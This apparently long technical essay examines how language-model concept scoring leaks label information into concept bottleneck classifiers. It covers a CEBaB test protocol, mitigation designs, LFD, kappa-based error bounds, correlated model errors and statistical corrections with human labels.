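The bird data show how human values can hide a leak. Human values can also make a leak appear where there is none, for instance when the scorer grades a concept more finely than the annotators' options allow. The same can happen when the bottleneck includes concepts that the annotators never scored. A classifier that also receives price scores should beat one that uses only human values for food and service, so both sides of the comparison have to use the same concepts. Even then, a service score that contains information about prices leaks by the conditional definition, whether or not anyone annotated prices.

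Annotators may also have halos, which reduce the measured leak if the scorer shares them. To put the scorer's figure in perspective, one can treat a single annotator as the scorer and use the other annotators' ratings as the human values. If the language model leaks no more than a typical person by this test, its figure may reflect shared halos or ambiguous texts, and is only weak evidence of a fault peculiar to the model.

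### A protocol for restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (2022) is a good dataset for such tests because it has human concept labels and edited reviews. According to *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022), it began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, which people edited to produce 15,089 texts in all. Five crowdworkers marked each text's view of the food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the text from one to five stars. Each edit targets one aspect. In a review of a jazz brunch, for example, an editor replaced praise for the server with "The only bad spot was the horrid service", and the majority rating dropped from five stars to four.

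The four aspects don't fully determine the overall review rating. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the dataset has no fixed rule for deriving the rating from the aspects, and adds the rating itself as a fifth concept to create one. A leakage test should omit this fifth concept because it restates the label. With only the four aspects, leaked label information can still improve predictions of the rating, so the test can detect it.

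A developer could proceed as follows:

1. **Prepare the data.** Predict whether the majority rating is at least four stars. Use the majority label for each aspect and drop texts without a majority. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the dataset's own training, development and test splits; check that every edited text is in the same split as its original, because the two are nearly identical.
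2. **Score the texts.** Ask the language model about each aspect in a separate call, with the same three options the crowdworkers had. Ask for the overall verdict in another call. Add a few irrelevant concepts that a word search can check, such as naming a day of the week.
3. **Fit the classifiers.** Train the same linear layer on the human values, on the scores and on both together. Treat "unknown" as a separate category, since a reader who can't tell what the reviewer thought of the noise hasn't called it average.
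4. **Calculate the measures.** Report concept accuracy, label accuracy, LEAK, CTL, ICL and $I(S;Y\mid C)$. Find the level expected by chance by shuffling scores among texts with the same human values. When estimating margins of error, keep each original and its edits together, or the sample will seem larger than it is.
5. **Set a human benchmark.** Hold out one crowdworker's answers at a time, treat them as scores and measure their leakage against the majority of the others. Measure the model against the same reduced majorities, so that both face equally noisy reference values.
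6. **Check the silent reviews.** Select texts where all five crowdworkers marked an aspect unknown. Count how often the model marks it positive or negative, separately for favourable and unfavourable reviews.
7. **Use the edits.** Take pairs in which an editor changed the food and the crowdworkers' labels for service stayed the same. See whether the model's service score moves with the food.

The edited pairs are the best protection against a wrong conclusion when $I(S;Y\mid C)$ is well above both chance and the human benchmark. If the service score also changes when only the food is edited, the rest of the review is influencing it. Otherwise, a finer reading of the service or an unannotated concept is the more likely explanation. Some pairs will contain an unintended change, as when an editor deletes a sentence about a meal that also mentioned the waiter, so a developer should read a sample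 of the pairs in which the score changed.

The edits alone don't show that the scorer guessed the verdict, because a remark about the food could affect the service score directly. Pairs in which the food remark changed but the scorer's verdict stayed the same can help distinguish these explanations. If the service score changes only when the verdict changes, a guess at the label is the more plausible explanation.

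CEBaB has been public since 2022, so a current model may have seen its texts and labels in training. A developer could guard against this by repeating the silent-review check on a few hundred recent reviews, labeled by readers who haven't seen the star rating.

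## Designs that limit leakage, and what they cost

A developer who finds a leak can change how the language model scores the texts, which concepts it scores, or how the statistical analysis accounts for the model's errors. Each of the seven designs below blocks only some of the routes from the label to the scores.

| Design | What it limits | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
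| Task-blind scoring | Task names and labels in the prompt | Guesses from the text, labels stated in the text | Lost context for ambiguous concepts |
| One concept per call | Earlier answers pulling later ones | A fresh guess in every call | One call per concept and text |
| A "not mentioned" answer | Guesses about texts that are silent on the concept | Guesses about vague remarks | Fewer informative scores |
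| Quoted evidence | Answers with no support in the text | Irrelevant quotations, stated labels | Longer answers that someone has to check |
| Text rules | All guesses by a language model | Stated labels, errors that vary with the label | Missed paraphrases |
| Separate models for proposing and scoring | The proposer's knowledge of the labels | The scorer's own guesses | Running two models |
| Human-labelled subset | Bias in the estimated weights | Leaks in individual scores | Annotators' time |

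None of the seven designs stops a concept from restating the label. Preventing that requires a filter on the concept definitions, and a filter can still miss restatements. For example, the filter in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) deletes concepts that contain a class name, but it would keep "mock sincerity" as a concept for sarcasm.

### Restricting what the scorer uses

Barlier and Skrlj combine task-blind scoring with separate models. But their program selects at most ten concepts from a pool that can grow to about 1,500, keeping those that improve the predictions most. This selection favors scores that contain a guess at the outcome.

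Scoring one concept per call is simple but multiplies the cost. Butler and colleagues, who score ten concepts in one call, would need ten calls per text. In Sunkavalli's essay test, separate calls roughly halved the measured halo effect.

A "not mentioned" option helps only if the scorer uses it, and the scorer might still answer "positive" for the review about the lamb. Requiring a quotation makes that harder. A program can check that the quoted words occur in the review but not that they are relevant, so "We will be back" would pass. A stricter version would use two calls. The first copies out every remark about the service, and the second scores those remarks without seeing the rest of the review. The second call then has little from which to infer the verdict, although the first call's choice of remarks could still be influenced by it. The second call also loses context, so it could miss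 that "lovely service" was sarcastic. This version is supported by reasoning rather than by a test.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare two texts and describe in its own words how they differ, instead of asking it about each concept in turn. A second call groups the differences into shared features, and a statistical model estimates every text's score on each feature from many such comparisons. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, the statistical model treats the omission as evidence that the two texts are similar on it. The statistical model also corrects for two biases, a preference for the text shown first and a tendency to mention some features more than others. It has no term for a general preference for one text, so if the language model favors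 one cover letter overall and therefore calls it stronger on every feature, the estimated scores will contain that halo effect.

Filtering concept annotations for reliability may also fail to remove the influence of a supplied label. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) run an object detector on each training image, but only for concepts that a language model proposed for the image's own class. They then keep the more confident detections, using a threshold that depends partly on how well the detections fit the true class. Even a perfectly reliable detection therefore reveals something about the class, because the detector was never run for other classes' concepts.

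### Text rules

A text rule is a fixed search pattern, such as one that finds a final game score. It can't infer the label, gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute. However, its errors can depend on the label. Suppose a rule for "mentions slow service" searches for "slow" or "waited". Angry reviewers use those words, while contented ones write that the kitchen took its time. Among reviews that do mention slow service, the rule returns "yes" more often for the unfavourable ones, so $I(S;Y\mid C)>0$ even though the rule doesn't infer the label. Renaming the concept "contains 'slow' or 'waited'" solves this because the rule is then always right about its concept, but the score now records only whether those words appear, not whether the review mentions slow service.

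### LLM-assisted Feature Discovery

The method that Wang and colleagues compared with the Text Bottleneck Model combines several of these designs. They call it LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, or LFD. Three models from different companies share the work: Grok-4-fast-reasoning proposes features, GPT-4o-mini scores them, and DeepSeek-chat scores them again as an independent examiner. It works as follows:

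1. **Choose texts to compare.** At first the proposer sees two random groups of texts, one for each label. After one to three accepted features, this usually stops helping. The program then switches to matched pairs, which are similar texts with opposite labels. It avoids the most similar pairs, because near-duplicates differ only in trivial ways.
2. **Propose features.** The proposer looks for whatever might explain the difference. A lexical proposal comes with a search pattern. A semantic proposal is a step-by-step reading procedure, for features such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative".
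3. **Test agreement.** The examiner applies the definition without seeing GPT-4o-mini's answers. The program calculates Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and rejects any feature below 0.70.
4. **Test usefulness.** The program keeps a feature only if it improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what the earlier features achieve. Wang and colleagues call this residual gain.
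5. **Test correlation with the label.** A gate can reject features whose correlation with the label exceeds a chosen limit. In the experiments the limit was 1, which no correlation can exceed, so the gate was off.
6. **Stop and prune.** When no new feature helps enough, the program removes any whose absence doesn't lower accuracy.

The matched pairs are meant to prevent concepts that restate the label. For example, if the proposer is asked what distinguishes two articles about the same football club, one on a match and one on the club's share price, it is more likely to mention a final score than "sports". Residual gain also helps, because a second concept that restates the label adds nothing to the first.

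Neither step stops the first such concept. No earlier concept makes it redundant, and the proposer starts with random groups, for which "is about sports" is an obvious answer. Two competent models would also agree on which articles are about sports. Wang and colleagues kept the gate off to test whether the other steps were enough, and no accepted feature had a correlation above 0.59 with the label. That is encouraging for these ten tasks, but a developer with a new task has little reason to leave the gate off.

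The finished LFD classifier can also apply its text rules without a language model, but its semantic features still need a reader for every new text.

### What a kappa of 0.70 guarantees

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on scoring errors from the kappa threshold. Suppose both models have the same error rate $\eta$, whether or not the concept applies, and their errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability

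$$(1-\eta)^2+\eta^2=1-2\eta(1-\eta).$$

If each model says "yes" for a share $p$ of the texts, they would agree by chance with probability $1-2p(1-p)$. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa=\frac{2p(1-p)-2\eta(1-\eta)}{2p(1-p)}=1-\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than ¼,

$$\kappa\le 1-4\eta(1-\eta)=(1-2\eta)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta\le\frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

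This assumes that the models do better than chance. A kappa of 0.70 gives $\eta\le(1-0.837)/2\approx 0.082$, an error rate of at most about 8 percent. The limit is stricter for rare concepts. If a concept applies to a tenth of the texts, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 3.5 percent.

The second step concerns the classifier. One trained on a limited number of texts does somewhat worse than the best possible one, and statistical theory puts a ceiling on the shortfall. Noise in the features multiplies that ceiling by

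$$\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.70}}\approx 1.20.$$

Wang and colleagues call this result stylized, and they single out the independence of errors as its most delicate assumption.

### When both models make the same guess

Leakage breaks that assumption. Suppose half of all reviews mention the service, half of those praise it, and two models score these reviews perfectly. The other half don't mention the service, so the right answer to "praises the service" is "no". But both models output "yes" for any of these reviews they classify as favourable. Each model classifies half of them that way, and the two models' answers match on 95 percent of them.

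The two models then agree on 97.5 percent of all reviews. Each outputs "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.95. Each model is wrong on a quarter of all reviews, although the formula puts the maximum at 1.3 percent. In reviews that don't mention the concept, each model's answer is always just its verdict. The concept would still pass a screen that requires a kappa of 0.70. A comparison with careful human answers would expose the problem, because kappa between a person and either model would be only 0.50.

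Research on other tasks suggests that models will share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

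A yes/no concept has only one wrong answer, so the important question is whether two models err on the same texts. Kim and colleagues' test on job applications comes closer to measuring this. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an error in a human rating shifts both differences in the same direction.

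Wang and colleagues looked for shared errors in their own features. On the task of recognising science and technology news, five semantic features had enough human ratings for a comparison. The average kappa was 0.75 between the two models and 0.39 between two people, and the models agreed more than the people did on four of the five features. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that the multiplier for this task is between about 1.30 and 1.45 instead of 1.20.

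The gap may have causes other than the models guessing the label. The models may have followed the written procedure more strictly than people recruited online, or shared a misreading unrelated to the label. The screen may also have widened the gap, since it keeps features on which the two models happen to agree, even for a bad reason. The Text Bottleneck Model's concepts, which had not passed such a screen, showed almost no gap on the same task (0.42 between models and 0.45 between people). With only five features, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough that model agreement can't substitute for human agreement.

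LFD's average kappa between models is much higher, at 0.97, partly because it includes text rules. These always have a kappa of 1, since anyone who runs the same search gets the same result. The screen therefore tests only the semantic features, and the average is a poor measure of agreement on them.

### Human agreement and accuracy

Comparing the classifier's scores with people's is the more useful check. For two tasks, at least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts, with 194 raters in all.

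| Task and comparison | LFD, average kappa | Text Bottleneck Model, average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, between people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm, model and human majority | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science news, between people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science news, model and human majority | 0.84 | 0.43 |

People applying LFD's definitions would mostly arrive at the scores the classifier used, which leaves little room for a hidden guess about the label. But the averages must include features scored by search patterns, because agreement between people on the five semantic features for science news was only 0.39. Reporting the semantic features separately for every task would show how much of the advantage comes from better reading procedures and how much from search patterns.

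These clearer features did not lower average accuracy. LFD's mean balanced accuracy over ten tasks was 0.708, against 0.707 for the Text Bottleneck Model, and each method scored higher on five tasks. Results on individual tasks differ a great deal. The table below also includes a classifier that uses as many single words as LFD has features, and a sparse probe, which predicts the label from an embedding and has no named concepts.

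| Task | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model | Single words | Sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement wording | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.485 | 0.585 |
| Loan applications | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.715 |
| Sports news | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.820 | 0.990 |
| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.570 | 0.750 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.740 | 0.870 |
| Mean of all ten tasks | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.658 | 0.790 |

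On sarcasm, LFD's 15 features are clear, but its score is not far above chance (0.5) and is 13 points below the Text Bottleneck Model's. The Text Bottleneck Model does just as well with "mock sincerity" alone, so the gap does not mean that LFD explains less. Wang and colleagues say that LFD suits tasks whose labels follow from rules that can be stated, whereas sarcasm depends on context, tone and combinations of cues.

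On deceptive reviews, a list of 22 single words reached 0.740, while LFD's 22 features reached 0.600. The demand for checkable features can't explain this gap, because words are as easy to check as any concept. LFD's search evidently missed simple cues.

All these figures come from one split of the data per task. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the search for features, which might find different features each time. A run on 1,000 texts takes 3 to 10 hours and costs $5 to $15, compared with $1 to $2 for the Text Bottleneck Model. By default, the final classifier is an ensemble of decision trees, so a user can check each feature but can't read its effect from a single weight. Someone who knows the rules can also easily reword a text to evade them.

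### Correcting the weights with human labels

Another approach is to accept that the scores contain errors and use human labels to correct the conclusions. This is worthwhile even when the errors cancel out on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which language models stand in for survey participants. The same problem can arise with concept scores. If half the reviews are favourable, and a scorer rates service 0.2 points too high in those and 0.2 too low in the unfavourable ones, its average error is zero, but it overstates the difference in service between the two groups by 0.4 points.

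Design-based supervised learning, a method from political science, corrects this with a random sample of human labels. For the average of a concept, it replaces each score $S_i$ with

$$S_i+\frac{R_i}{\rho_i}\,(C_i-S_i).$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. If people label a random tenth of the texts, each error they find counts ten times. If the scorer finds praise for the service in 60 percent of favourable reviews, and the labelled sample shows that this is 15 percentage points too high, the corrected figure is 45 percent. For a regression, the method applies the same correction to each text's contribution to the equations that determine the weights.

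The method requires no assumption about why the scorer errs. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), it needs only sampling probabilities that are known and not too close to zero. Replacing the model's scores with human ones wherever they exist leaves the bias in the remaining scores. Camuffo and colleagues consider a sample of 5 to 10 percent of the texts typically sufficient. The correction also makes it less risky to use soft scores, which keep the model's full probabilities instead of only its top answer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that soft scores can make the corrected estimates more precise.

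The method corrects the weights so that they describe how the label relates to the true concept, which is what an analyst wants to know. The service score of an individual review still leaks as much as before. A developer also can't just put the corrected weights into the classifier, because those weights suit sound scores and the classifier would still be using leaky ones.

A developer can improve the individual scores by training the scorer on human labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) do this for images. Experts annotate a small part of the data, and a statistical model extends their annotations to images with similar embeddings. The resulting concepts were more accurate than those from a vision-language model alone, even when the experts annotated only 1 percent of the data. But the soft scores still come from an embedding that contains much more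 than the concept, so better accuracy doesn't rule out leakage.

### Several models in place of human labels

If human labels are too expensive, agreement patterns among several models can partly replace them. In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) use at least three models. From the way their answers coincide, the method estimates how often each model says "yes" when the concept is present ($t$) and when it is absent ($f$). It then converts each answer $S$ into

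$$M=\frac{S-f}{t-f}.$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, a "yes" counts as 1.14 and a "no" as −0.29. These values average 1 over texts with the concept and 0 over texts without it. The full method combines the converted answers of several models so that small errors in $t$ and $f$ have little effect.

The method lets the rates differ between favourable and unfavourable reviews, so it can handle a model that finds too much praise in favourable ones. But it fails when several models err on the same favourable reviews for a reason the analysis leaves out. Egami and Shin therefore also let the rates depend on the text's embedding, which may capture a gushing tone. They recommend using models from different families and treating two models from one family as a single source.

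They tested the method on 1,412 complaints to Chinese officials, asking how an accusation of wrongdoing affected whether the officials passed the complaint upwards. The weight based on expert labels was −1.04. Three language models, each used alone, gave weights from −1.87 to −0.39. The correction with 500 expert labels gave −1.28, and the combination of the three models, without expert labels, gave −0.84. Across 500 resamples, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the expert result 98 percent of the time for the correction, 86 percent for the combination, and at most 57 percent for any single model.

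Combining models was clearly better than using one, but 86 percent falls short of the intended 95 percent. Shared errors are a plausible reason, since two of the three models were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. With three models and a yes/no concept, the data also can't test the independence assumption, because the method uses all seven available quantities to estimate seven unknowns. Adding a fourth model would leave six extra quantities for testing the assumption.

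Without an assumption of this kind, agreement between models proves very little. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if we assume nothing about how the models' errors depend on each other, their answers are compatible with any share of texts having the concept, from none to all.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that classifiers often need some leakage, which all these designs treat as a fault. Real concept lists are incomplete, and a classifier that uses only the listed concepts can't predict what depends on the missing ones. Users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy for a cleaner explanation, so the classifier has to get the missing information some other way.

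He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has two parts, one for the concept itself and a remainder $R$. The first condition, sufficiency, is that the remainders supply what the concepts lack:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

The second, localisation, is that all the information a concept carries about the label is in the concept's own part, which is the part a user overwrites. A correction then changes the concept without changing the other information.

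To encourage this, he sets all concepts to their true values during training and penalises the network if it still predicts the wrong label. The network therefore has to learn to use the corrected concepts and keep the missing information elsewhere.

His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 annotated concepts. One classifier can use only those concepts, while a hybrid classifier can also use 500 numbers with no assigned meaning.

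| Measure | Concepts only | Hybrid with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUROC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid gained about 26 points, and its descriptions of the birds were not noticeably worse. Its accuracy rose as the experimenter corrected concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded the other classifier's accuracy with all 22 concepts correct. The two classifiers also weighted the inputs similarly. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most important inputs for a species, compared with 4.5 for two concept-only classifiers trained from different random starting points. The overlap was 2.0 for a hybrid without the penalty.

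These results show that leakage sometimes makes corrections useless, but not always. Several leaky classifiers gained nothing from corrections until he added the penalty. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a similar failure on another image dataset, where ordinary bottlenecks were accurate but correcting their concepts was ineffective. The bird data may also make corrections look more effective than they are, because the reference values partly reveal the species.

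### What this means for someone correcting a concept

The hybrid keeps its extra information outside the concept scores. A language model that answers "positive", "negative" or "not mentioned" has no separate place for that information, so any leaked information has to be encoded in the same number as the concept, and correcting that number erases both.

In the review about the lamb, for example, if a user corrects the unfounded "positive" for service to 0, the prediction drops by 0.6 stars, although the reviewer is just as delighted. The correction probably makes the prediction worse, because the classifier had been using the service score as a sign of delight.

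A developer who accepts Espinosa Zarlenga's argument could give that delight its own input, such as the language model's direct rating, labeled "overall impression". The service score would then be 0 from the start, and although the impression restates the label, the user would see how many stars came from it. If the developer fitted all the weights together, the impression would probably dominate the prediction, so it would be better to fit the concepts first, using values assigned by people, and then fit the impression only to what they leave unexplained. This extends his argument to a case he did not test, since his experiments use image networks. His own penalty also requires reference concept values in training, and developers use language models as scorers largely to avoid collecting those.

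Someone who wants to audit the classifier still gets only a partial explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are useful, and that even a classifier without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its concept list is incomplete. The second point holds for the label but not for the classifier's own output. A bottleneck with sound scores may be wrong about a loan applicant, but its answer depends only on the listed concepts, and the applicant can dispute each of them. If most of the decision comes from an unnamed remainder, correcting every concept may change nothing, and the applicant can't find out what to contest.
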